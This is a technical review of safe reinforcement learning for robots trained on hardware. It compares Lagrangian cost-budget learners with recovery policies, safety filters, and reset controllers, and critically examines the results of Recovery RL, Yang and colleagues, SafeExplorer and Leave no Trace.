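# Combining Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning with recovery policies and safety filters during robot training

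## Why give a learner with a cost budget a second controller?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the learner receives the state of the world (for a robot, joint angles, body tilt and perhaps a camera image), sends an action to the motors and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Over many attempts, or episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. Much robot learning happens in simulation, where a fall damages nothing. Some groups train on the physical robot instead, because simulators never quite match the robot or the ground under it, and a policy that works in simulation often does worse on the real machine.

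When a robot trains on hardware, mistakes take time to fix and can damage parts. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained the four-legged robot Minitaur on real surfaces. Each reset after a fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode, and repeated falls could damage the motors. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. Learning stops until somebody wipes up the milk and puts the carton back. For reasons like these, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, calls for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy.

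Some hybrid designs combine a learner that tries to keep average cost within a budget with a second controller meant to step in when harm is imminent. One reason to add the second controller is that the budget limits only the average cost.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formulation adds a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. Cost can be anything an engineer wants to limit, such as one unit per bump, the energy the motors draw, or the time the body spends tilted too far. Write J_R for the expected total reward of an episode under a policy π, J_C for the expected total cost, and d for the budget, the average cost allowed per episode. The problem is then:

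maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Many of them discount later rewards and costs, which changes the totals but not the idea.

A Lagrangian learner turns the constraint into a price. It maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. Since λd does not depend on the policy, the policy is in effect maximising reward minus λ times cost. The learner sets the price itself, by repeating a second update alongside the policy's own:

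λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

When measured cost exceeds the budget, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and when cost is below the budget, λ falls. The step size η sets how fast λ changes, and the max keeps it from going negative, which would reward the robot for causing harm. The engineer only has to decide how many bumps per episode are tolerable, not how many metres of forward progress a bump is worth. If training settles, either cost is below the budget and λ is zero, or cost is exactly at the budget and λ is whatever value holds it there.

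### Why the learner goes over budget while it trains

The multiplier λ rises only after the robot has incurred the cost. With a budget of 25 units, a step size of 0.01, a starting λ of zero and an early policy that averages 75 units per episode, each update adds 0.5 to λ. If λ must reach 3 before the penalty for a shortcut through the obstacles outweighs its reward, the robot first collects six rounds of data over budget. λ also falls slowly. Once cost drops to 10 units, λ loses only 0.15 per update, so the robot stays too cautious until λ is low enough for the shortcut's reward to outweigh the penalty again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation between violation and over-caution and attributes it to multiplier adjustments that lag behind the policy.

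Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings with control theory. Because λ adds up past excess cost, the update is an integral controller, the kind that responds to accumulated error, and such controllers tend to overshoot. The mathematics is short in the simpler case where cost has to equal the budget. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise (negative reward) and g the excess cost. Gradient training in continuous time gives

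ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg

where α is the learning rate of the multiplier. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the one for λ yields

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation has the form of a damped oscillator. The last term pulls the policy towards the budget like a spring, and the matrix A, which comes from the curvature of reward and cost, supplies the damping. When damping is weak, the policy swings past the budget and back. Even if the system converges, the equation doesn't keep g below zero along the way. The convergence proofs also assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the learner may therefore go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

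Learners with a cost budget can exceed it for much of training. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four standard algorithms with the plain multiplier update on two simulated car tasks. The learners were over budget for 55–81% of training, depending on algorithm and task. A PID update, which also reacts to the present size of the excess and its rate of change, lowered this to 45–73%. The paper's own update, which estimates disturbances and cancels them, lowered it further, to 29–71%. A better multiplier rule therefore helps, sometimes a lot, but a robot in any of these runs would still have spent a good part of its training over budget.

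A robot is most prone to accidents at the start of training. A new policy has random parameters and explores by adding more randomness, so its first actions bear no relation to what is safe. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for unsafe behavior, is often zero at that point as well, sometimes by design. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) describes a robotics method that keeps all multipliers at zero until the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. This is sensible, since a multiplier that rises early can make the learner reduce cost and ignore the task, but it also means that a physical robot's early accidents carry no penalty.

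Even a perfectly tuned multiplier would not rule out a severe failure, because the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose it allows one unit of cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and 100 units in the hundredth meets the budget exactly, even if it incurs those 100 units by breaking the robot's arm against a table. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of expected-cost budgets, which can still permit "rare but catastrophic failures".

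### Soft costs and hard limits

Whether that gap matters depends on what the cost stands for. A soft cost is one the robot may incur within a budget, such as energy, wear on the gears, or light contact with a soft object. A hard limit rules out events that must never happen, such as a fall that breaks a leg or a collision with a person. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make a similar distinction in *SB-TRPO*, arguing that a positive budget suits resource use and wear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Brunke and colleagues rank guarantees in three levels. At the highest, the constraint holds at every time step; at the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability; at the lowest, where they place the expected-cost budget, the system merely encourages the constraint to hold.

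Setting the budget to zero works badly because of the update rule. Cost is never negative, so with d = 0 the term J_C − d is never negative either, and λ can rise but cannot fall. Every early accident leaves λ permanently higher, even if it came from random exploration and would never have happened again. This fits what Wagner and colleagues report of Lagrangian methods when no cost is allowed. The policies are unsafe when the penalty is small and barely attempt the task when it is large, and the results depend heavily on the settings. Their alternative drops the multiplier, but it assumes that training takes place in simulation or somewhere else that contains the accidents, so it does not help a robot that learns on hardware.

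Hybrid designs use a Lagrange multiplier to penalize soft costs and an intervener to prevent violations of hard limits. An intervener is any controller that can replace or change the learner's action before it reaches the robot. Each is poorly suited to the other's job. No single action drains a battery, so a controller that checks only for imminent danger won't intervene, whereas a penalty on total energy use works well. A collision depends on a few actions in the last half second, and a multiplier that updates once per batch of episodes changes too late to prevent it.

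The line between the two is partly an engineering choice. Ha and colleagues applied the cost to torso tilt rather than to falling itself, with limits of 15 degrees in pitch and 30 degrees in roll, because a robot that stays level seldom falls. Tilt is harmless in itself, so it makes a good soft cost. Their robot fell much less often as a result, but the design had no way to stop a fall already under way.

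*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes a similar division and recommends soft penalties while the policy trains and hard filters when it runs. That guideline suits a policy that trains in simulation and then moves to a machine. A robot that learns on hardware needs both at once because it runs the policy while training it. Adding the filter only after training also creates a mismatch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) notes that a policy trained without a filter encounters an unfamiliar distribution of states once a filter starts to alter its actions.

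The second controller has its own drawbacks. A filter needs a fairly accurate model of the robot to guarantee anything, and it will block some actions that would have been fine. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that frequent or abrupt interventions can also disrupt the gradients the learner trains on and make online learning unstable.

### The interveners and the training loop

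Three kinds of intervener recur in this work.

A recovery policy takes over when the robot is near danger, steers it back to safer states, and then returns control to the learner. Recovery RL decides when to switch using a safety critic, a learned estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation, given a state and an action.

A safety filter checks every action and changes only those it finds unsafe, often by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is non-negative when the robot is safe. The filter allows only actions that keep this function from decreasing faster than permitted. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies a CBF while a humanoid robot learns to climb stairs.

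A reset controller returns the robot to a state from which learning can continue, for instance by standing it up after a fall. It can also act before any harm occurs. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design in which a reset policy took over once a value estimate fell below a threshold.

A second controller adds a stage to the training loop between the learner and the motors. The proposed action is the one the learner requests, and the executed action is the one the robot takes after any intervention.

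```
   state s
      |
      v
   learner proposes an action  (a_prop)
      |
      v
   intervener checks a_prop in state s
      |                         |
      | safe                    | unsafe
      v                         v
   a_exec = a_prop           a_exec = replacement
      |                         |
      +-----------+-------------+
                  |
                  v
   robot executes a_exec
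   sensors return reward r, cost c, next state s'
                  |
                  v
   memory stores (s, action, r, c, s')
        [A] stored action: a_prop or a_exec?
        [B] stored cost: c follows from a_exec,
            not from a_prop
                  |
                  v
   update the policy, using reward minus λ × cost
   update λ, using average stored cost minus d
                  |
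                  +----> back to the top with s'
```

The two marked points can bias what the learner learns from its experience only when there is an intervener, because without one the two actions are always identical.

At point A, the designer has to choose which action to store in the learner's memory. Suppose the learner proposes full speed towards a wall and the intervener brakes. If the memory stores "brake", the learner gets good data about braking but none about what happens when it proposes full speed, so it may keep proposing it. If the memory stores "full speed", the record pairs that action with a gentle stop. That is physically wrong, but it accurately describes the filtered environment, which is the learning problem the agent faces when the intervener counts as part of the world. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action for this reason.

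When the second controller prevents a collision, the sensors record no collision cost. The multiplier update uses that zero, so λ, the weight on safety costs in the learner's objective, can fall while the learner still proposes dangerous actions.

### What counts as a hybrid

Authors use "hybrid" and related words loosely. Some designs put a multiplier in the task learner, the part that learns the job itself. Others have no multiplier and run an ordinary reward-maximising learner beside a recovery policy or a filter. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines elements of both, but at different times. During training, a multiplier-style penalty discourages violations of a stability condition, and a projection corrects actions only once the policy is in use. The table sorts the designs mentioned so far by what happens during training.

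| Design | Multiplier in the task learner? | Second controller during training | True pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Yes | Rejects actions that the safety critic rates too risky | Yes |
| Ha and colleagues | Yes | Automatic resets between episodes; no check on single actions | Only in the weak sense of a learner plus resets |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues (Recovery RL) | No | Learned recovery policy | No |
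| Oh and colleagues | No | Safety filter on every action | No |
| *CBF-RL* | No; safety terms in the reward | CBF filter | No |
| *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* | Yes, as a penalty on instability | None; the projection acts only after training | No |

Recovery RL deliberately omits the Lagrange multiplier. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy performs worse at the task when it has two conflicting aims, exploring the task and avoiding constraint violations, so they give each aim its own policy.

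Even the clearest example of a multiplier combined with an intervener does not neatly assign soft costs to one and hard limits to the other. In the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, the learner samples several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold, and falls back on the least risky candidate if none passes. The multiplier penalises the policy whenever the same estimate exceeds the same threshold. Both parts therefore act on one hard limit, a fall or a dropped object, and the method includes no soft cost. A robot that is penalised for wear while an intervener guards against collisions is a different arrangement. Results from designs without a multiplier are evidence about interveners, not about that combination.

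## How do recovery and reset policies take over and hand back?

A recovery or reset policy needs one rule for taking control from the learner and another for giving it back. The takeover rule determines which accidents the policy can prevent, and the return rule determines how much of the robot's time is left for learning the task. If the return rule is poor, control can switch back and forth between the two policies many times a second.

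This section starts with Recovery RL because most of the later designs described here use its structure or respond to it. None of these designs truly pairs a Lagrangian learner with an intervener, since none adjusts a multiplier in its task learner. Lagrangian learners appear only as baselines against which researchers compare a new design.

### The safety critic in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues split control between a task policy, which only maximises reward, and a recovery policy, which only reduces risk. At each time step, one policy or the other acts, and together they form the composite policy.

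The designer supplies a cost signal c that equals 1 when the robot is in a violating state, such as touching a wall, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first violation. The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes action a in state s and the composite policy acts from then on:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = E[c_t + γ_risk c_{t+1} + γ_risk² c_{t+2} + …]

The discount factor γ_risk lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant violations less weight than near ones. With γ_risk = 1, Q_risk is the probability that a violation happens at some later point.

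The critic learns this quantity from single steps, using a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one step through the value of the next:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

If the current state is a violation, the factor (1 − c_t) is zero, so later violations are ignored and the risk is exactly 1. Otherwise the risk is the discounted risk of the next step. Without the factor (1 − c_t), a robot leaning on the wall for ten steps would count as ten violations, and the estimate could rise above 1 and no longer be a probability. For each recorded step, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the higher estimate, which makes it err towards caution.

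An action counts as safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold, ε_risk. The critic estimates risk from the state and action together, so it can reject an unsafe action before the robot executes it. A critic that rated only states could detect the danger only after the robot had reached a dangerous state.

The discount and the threshold together limit how early the recovery policy can act. Suppose a proposed action would make a collision k steps later unavoidable. An exact critic gives that action a risk of γ_risk^k. In one simulated task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of γ_risk = 0.75 and a threshold of ε_risk = 0.25. If the collision is four steps away, the risk is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 and the recovery policy takes over. If it is five steps away, the risk is 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, so the action goes through and the recovery policy can no longer prevent the collision. With an exact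 critic, these settings therefore suit a robot that can stop within about four steps. A larger γ_risk gives earlier warning, but in the critics that Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted, too large a value spread high risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The estimate also depends on how well the recovery policy works. Since the critic evaluates the composite policy, it rates an action as risky only if recovery is unlikely to save the robot afterwards. This allows the learner to go fairly close to danger, but the boundary between safe and risky actions moves whenever the task or recovery policy changes. *RECREG* (2026), a later recovery-based design, ties its safe set to the backup policy alone, so the set grows as the backup policy improves. Unlike Recovery RL, it also builds safety into the task policy's value update.

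### Switching and training

At each time step, Recovery RL goes through the same sequence:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action in the current state.
3. If the risk is at or below ε_risk, the robot executes the proposal. If it is higher, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
4. The algorithm stores the outcome in two memories, or buffers.
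5. It updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic.

The critic checks each new proposal in the same way, and the task policy regains control as soon as one passes. There is no separate rule for handing control back, so a recovery may last a single step.

The task buffer, used to train the task policy, holds the state, proposed action, reward and next state. The recovery buffer, used to train the critic, holds the state, executed action, cost and next state, because the critic has to learn what the robot's actual movements lead to. When the task buffer didn't store the proposed actions, the task policy rarely succeeded.

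The task policy is plain soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Its objective has no cost term, so when it proposes an action that is too risky, the only consequence for the task policy is that the robot executes a different action.

A critic with random parameters would be useless in the first episodes, when the task policy is most erratic. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train the critic and the recovery policy beforehand on examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, a simple script placed the agent at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, another script guided a gripper towards the blocks and added noise near the target so that the gripper often knocked something over. The examples do not have to include successful completions of the task. In the basic block task, 363 of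 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation, and in one maze, 1,163 of 10,000 did. Pretraining therefore moves some accidents to a stage where a person can supervise and choose them.

The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a neural network that maps each state directly to an action and is trained to choose actions with a low Q_risk. The model-based version learns to predict how the robot moves. At each step it simulates many short action sequences, adds up the critic's risk estimates along each, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. It then plans again from the new state. This method, known as model predictive control, takes more computation, but it bases each choice on the critic's estimates at several moments instead of one.

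### What the simulations found

The simulations cover six tasks. In three navigation tasks, an agent observes only its position and must avoid obstacles or maze walls. In a fourth, the agent navigates a maze using only images. In the other two, a gripper must lift a red block out of a group without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. One of these adds a second arm that keeps moving through the workspace.

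Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained SAC and five safe-learning methods. One of the five subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The other four add a weighted risk estimate from the safety critic to the learner's objective. One of these lowers the weight on a fixed schedule, and the other three adjust it during training, as a Lagrangian learner does. One of those three, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, also rejects risky actions. All four critic-based methods received a critic pretrained on the same data as Recovery RL's, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. In these methods the risk estimate changes what the task policy learns, whereas in Recovery RL it determines when another policy takes over.

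No baseline combined a multiplier with a separate recovery policy, so the experiment cannot show whether adding a multiplier to Recovery RL would have helped.

Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations, averaged over ten random seeds per task, was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The model-based version did well throughout, but the model-free version was much weaker on the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. That seems plausible, since a policy trained only to find actions the critic rates as safe will also find some that it wrongly rates as safe.

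In tests on the basic block task, Recovery RL's performance fell sharply without pretraining, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. Recovery RL still did well when pretrained on 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000, and became clearly worse only below 1,000.

The recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation occurred. It was in control for 95–98% of violations in the basic block task, depending on the version, 83–86% in the maze with known positions, and 58–72% in the image maze. The moving arm was harder to anticipate, and recovery was active in 55% of violations with the model-free version and 27% with the model-based one. Recovery was not active in any of the violations on the physical robot.

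Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high figures encouraging because the critic had detected the danger and could have triggered a call to a human supervisor. But the count does not distinguish violations caused by a weak recovery policy from those caused by a late warning. If the critic triggers recovery one step before an unavoidable collision, the violation counts as a recovery failure because recovery is active at impact, even though a supervisor called at that point could not have prevented it either.

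### How far the ratio favours the method

The size of the reported advantage depends on the measure. Thananjeyan and colleagues compute

(total successes + 1) / (total violations + 1)

and tune every method to maximise it. Consider a cautious method with 100 successes and one violation, and a bolder one with 400 successes and 15 violations. The cautious method scores 50.5 and the bolder one about 25, although the bolder one completed the task four times as often. A second violation would cut the cautious method's score by a third. The ratio is thus most generous to methods that almost never violate the constraint, and Recovery RL came close to that in the two simplest navigation tasks. In addition, a violation ends the episode, so it raises the denominator and also removes a chance to raise the numerator.

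Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious a violation is. Most engineers would prefer the cautious method if a violation means a broken arm, but they might not if it means a light bump.

The tuning procedure also gave Recovery RL some advantage. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose γ_risk and ε_risk for Recovery RL first, then used the same values for the other methods. They tuned the penalty weights separately for most baselines, but gave the method of Srinivasan and colleagues the weights that worked best for a different Lagrangian baseline. The multiplier's initial value strongly affected results, so the borrowed weights may have worsened that method's performance. But this sensitivity is also a drawback on a physical robot, where each trial needed to choose the value takes time and risks damage. Recovery RL was less sensitive to its threshold in the one task where they compared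 the two.

The separate counts of successes and violations support the ranking, but not any particular factor between 2 and 20. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, in every task except the one with the moving arm, and it was among the safest methods in all six. When a baseline was safer, Recovery RL completed the task more often. Recovery RL therefore seems to have been better overall in these simulations. How much better depends on how many successes one violation is worth, and the ratio fixes that value regardless of the robot.

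### Why control can oscillate

Recovery RL returns control as soon as one proposal passes the check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, identify a problem with this immediate hand-back. Suppose a four-legged robot leans too far to the left while its task policy is in control. The recovery policy straightens the robot just enough to leave the danger zone, then returns control. The task policy has learned nothing in the meantime, so it leans the robot left again. Control may switch many times while the robot neither walks nor stands safely, and the task policy gets little chance to explore.

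Yang and colleagues replace the critic with two explicit rules. The takeover rule uses a trigger set, a list of conditions under which the robot is close to falling but a recovery policy can still save it. For a simulated 24 kg Laikago robot, the recovery policy takes over when any of these holds:

- the body is lower than 0.4 m or higher than 0.55 m;
- roll or pitch exceeds 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees;
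- sideways speed exceeds 0.5 m/s, or roll speed exceeds 0.5 radians per second.

A fall, by contrast, means a body height below 0.1 m. The distance between the two gives the recovery policy room to work.

The second rule applies only while the recovery policy is in control. Before handing back, the system predicts what would happen if the task policy acted for the next w steps. It uses a simplified model of the robot's body, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action:

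s' = As + Ba

The task policy resumes only if none of the predicted states falls in the trigger set. Otherwise, the recovery policy keeps control and the system repeats the check at the next step. The condition for returning to the task policy is therefore stricter than the condition for switching to the recovery policy, which control theorists call hysteresis. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

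Yang and colleagues first considered searching for the shortest recovery after which the task policy could continue safely, but the search was too slow for a robot with limited onboard computing. The simpler check only determines whether it is safe to hand back control now.

The prediction is only as accurate as the model used to make it. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much an inaccurate model can reduce performance, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the real robot also follows linear dynamics, which legged robots do only approximately and over short periods. The bound applies to performance on a tracking task, not to the number of falls.

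In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), the algorithm subtracts 1 from the task learner's reward for every step under the recovery policy. Without this penalty, the learner could rely on recovery to keep the robot upright and would have no reason to stop triggering it. The penalty resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but it is fixed and there is no budget to adjust it against, so the design does not truly combine Lagrangian learning with a recovery policy. The engineer must choose the size of the penalty, which a Lagrangian learner would adjust during training. Yang also acknowledges that the team tuned some of the switching parameters by hand.

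### What the look-ahead changes

In simulation, Yang and colleagues tested walking while using little energy, walking with the feet close together (the "catwalk"), balancing on two legs, and pacing. Their method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the baselines, with comparable or better reward. There were four baselines, none of them a Lagrangian learner: an unconstrained learner, one with a fixed penalty for falling, a constrained method based on projection, and Recovery RL.

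The robot still fell in 7.19% of 13,600 training attempts at the two-leg task, or nearly 1,000 times. It fell in 9.50% of pacing attempts, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of that rate to the takeover itself. The recovery policy used a different gait, so the robot had to change its leg movements abruptly and began to wobble.

Their tests on the catwalk task vary the length of the look-ahead, with each step lasting 0.016 seconds:

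| Method | Falls | Uses of recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 steps | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

A look-ahead of 20 steps, about a third of a second, reduced falls by 63% but increased use of the recovery policy by 83%. Yang and colleagues introduced the check partly to reduce recovery use, but recovery use rose except for a slight drop at five steps. The robot seems to have become safer because the recovery policy stayed in control for longer. The table counts uses of the recovery policy rather than changes of control, so it doesn't directly show how much oscillation remained.

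Without look-ahead, the trigger set led to almost as many falls as Recovery RL, and the difference was within the variation between runs. But it used the recovery policy less than a quarter as often and earned far more reward. In this task, then, the explicit trigger set mainly avoided unnecessary takeovers, and the look-ahead prevented falls.

When Yang and colleagues tightened the trigger set by halving the permitted sideways and roll speeds, falls dropped from 335 to 275, but recovery use more than doubled and reward fell from 1,575 to 677. A trigger set has to match what the recovery policy can handle. If it is too tight, the task policy hardly gets to practise the unusual movements it needs to learn.

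On the physical robot, limited computing time led them to drop the look-ahead and keep each recovery going for one second.

### The objection to worst-case critics

Yang and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's poor result to its critic. They say that such critics learn in simulation from a policy meant to cause as many violations as possible. The critic therefore estimates how likely a fall is if the robot keeps acting to cause one, so it rates even a slight lean as dangerous. The policy being trained on the robot makes mistakes, but it isn't trying to fall. This mismatch can make the system too cautious, or leave it unprepared for the kinds of fall that the learning policy does cause.

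The objection applies more to their version of Recovery RL than to the original. Thananjeyan and colleagues also pretrained on deliberate violations, but they kept updating the critic on data from the composite policy, which should gradually correct the mismatch. However, the correction may be slow where it matters most, for safe actions that the critic wrongly rates as dangerous. The recovery policy replaces these actions, so the robot never executes them and collects no direct evidence that they are safe.

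A second objection is that neural networks can be unreliable in states unlike those in their training data. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) keep the same critic equation but have the critic also estimate how well its data support each prediction. The recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk is high or poorly supported. They tested this on two simulated robot tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three and carrying a nut to a peg.

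In the nut task, an ordinary critic identified 23% of the unsafe attempts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe attempts, was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. The new critic identified 66% and reached 0.75. With the same recovery policy, switching to the new critic reduced unsafe events during training from 358 to 310 in the nut task and from 220 to 154 in the block task. When Shithil and Liu removed the uncertainty rule from their method, the advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from intervening when the critic had little evidence. The nut task also shows that a large improvement in detection may reduce unsafe events only modestly.

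Shithil and Liu's task learner also has no multiplier, and they don't solve the hand-back problem. Control returns as soon as a proposal passes both tests, and they list repeated switching near failure boundaries early in training as a remaining limitation.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) moves the look-ahead to the takeover decision. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, on successful and failed demonstrations. Before the robot acts, the model predicts the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the discounted violations. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. In the paper's manipulation tasks, a short prediction was enough to prevent many failures. This replaces the worst-case assumption with a prediction of what the current task policy would do, provided the model is accurate. Like the other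 designs, it has a risk threshold but no multiplier in the task learner.

### When the recovery policy is weak

All of these rules depend on the recovery policy being able to save the robot. Recovery RL trains it partly while the robot is learning the task. Shithil and Liu train it in advance on demonstrations of recovery and then stop updating it, citing the danger of experimenting near a failure. Li and colleagues do the same, citing the scarcity of failure data. A frozen policy is predictable, but it cannot adapt when the learner gets into a new kind of trouble.

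Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that replacing risky actions speeds up learning. The benefit increases with the share of proposed actions that are risky and decreases with the recovery policy's failure rate. The argument assumes that safe actions are, on average, also better for the task than risky ones. That may hold when any accident ends the attempt, but it is less plausible when the quickest route to the goal runs close to an obstacle.

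*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens when recovery often fails. Daneshmand and colleagues took two methods of handling training data, one from Recovery RL and one from Yang and colleagues, and adapted them to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from its own recent behaviour. Both versions used the same pretrained recovery policy and the same safe region, which widened on a set schedule during training. They reported reward and falls separately over ten seeds, which avoids the problem with the ratio.

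On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, the recovery policy completed 97–100% of its interventions in a replay test. During training, the robot fell 17,458 times with plain PPO, 12,859 times with PPO plus a Lagrange multiplier but no recovery policy, 5,410 times with the version based on Yang and colleagues, and 1,753 times with the Recovery RL version.

The result reversed on Ant, another simulated four-legged body, where the recovery policy completed only 70–91% of its interventions. Plain PPO fell about 37,600 times, the Recovery RL version about 52,000 and the version based on Yang and colleagues about 55,200. Both recovery versions also earned less reward than plain PPO. The Lagrangian learner fell 3,586 times and earned much more reward than any of these. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the learner keeps entering unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the learner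 never learns to avoid those states by itself.

This is not a full test of either original method. The Recovery RL version had no safety critic, and its way of storing data suits SAC better than PPO. Still, the large contrast between the two robots suggests that a recovery policy may not make the penalty on the learner unnecessary. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before any task training begins. On a third simulated body, recovery policies that were too weak led to roughly three times as many falls as plain PPO.

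Training a good recovery policy also causes falls. *SafeExplorer*, a modified PPO with a recovery policy and no Lagrange multiplier, reduced falls by a factor of 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1 compared with plain PPO. When Daneshmand and colleagues included the falls from training the recovery policy, the factors dropped to 2.0 and 2.8. Reusing the policy for several tasks spreads these extra falls across them. The falls matter less if the pretraining happens in simulation, but the recovery policy then has to work on the real robot as well.

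### Returning all the way to the start

A reset policy aims to do more than a recovery policy. It returns the robot to where an episode begins, so that the next attempt can start without human help. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains such a policy alongside the task policy and also uses it to prevent accidents, on the grounds that an action is safe if the robot can undo it.

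The task policy receives the usual reward. The reset policy receives a reward for reaching states where episodes normally start, such as standing upright near the origin. It also learns a value function, Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well it could reset after a given action. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of success.

Before the robot executes a proposed action, the system checks whether

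Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the value is too low, the system blocks the action and ends the attempt early, and the reset policy takes over. Control returns to the task policy only after a whole reset episode, so the two policies cannot alternate from one step to the next. If the reset policy fails to reach a starting state in N consecutive episodes, the system triggers a hard reset, in which a person puts the robot back.

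With this approach, nobody has to define a violation or collect examples of one. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes a puck that can slide out of reach. The reset policy learns that it cannot bring back a lost puck, so its value for pushes that lose the puck becomes low. At first the reset policy can return only from states close to the start, so the system tends to block actions that lead further away. The permitted region grows as the reset policy improves.

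The same mechanism can create gradually harder exercises. For a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and colleagues started with the peg in the hole. The task policy removed it and the reset policy learned to put it back. Early aborts happened close to the hole at first, then further away as the reset policy improved, until it could insert the peg from outside. A learner that practised only insertion never solved the task.

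The results all come from simulation and show fewer hard resets, the measure Eysenbach and colleagues cared about most. With the puck, their method reached the same final reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. With a running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck below the cliff. Raising Q_min made the system more careful. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 removed 78% of hard resets without lengthening training. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut hard resets with the puck by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. The grid-world figure is a median over ten seeds. The other experiments used five, and their medians include only the seeds that solved the task, so they may look slightly better than a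 typical run.

Reliable value estimates matter here as much as they do for a safety critic. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several value functions, usually 20, and compared their predictions. With just one value function, the agent failed the puck task and still required many hard resets. They also tried different rules for combining the estimates. In the grid world, aborting only when all the estimates were low allowed much better exploration than aborting when any one of them was low. In the more realistic tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

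The system must get stuck in an irreversible state, or a similar one, at least once to learn that it is irreversible. It also treats every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than losing a block. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest assigning different costs to different resets, which would bring the design closer to a cost budget, but they did not test this. Their task learner also has no Lagrange multiplier.

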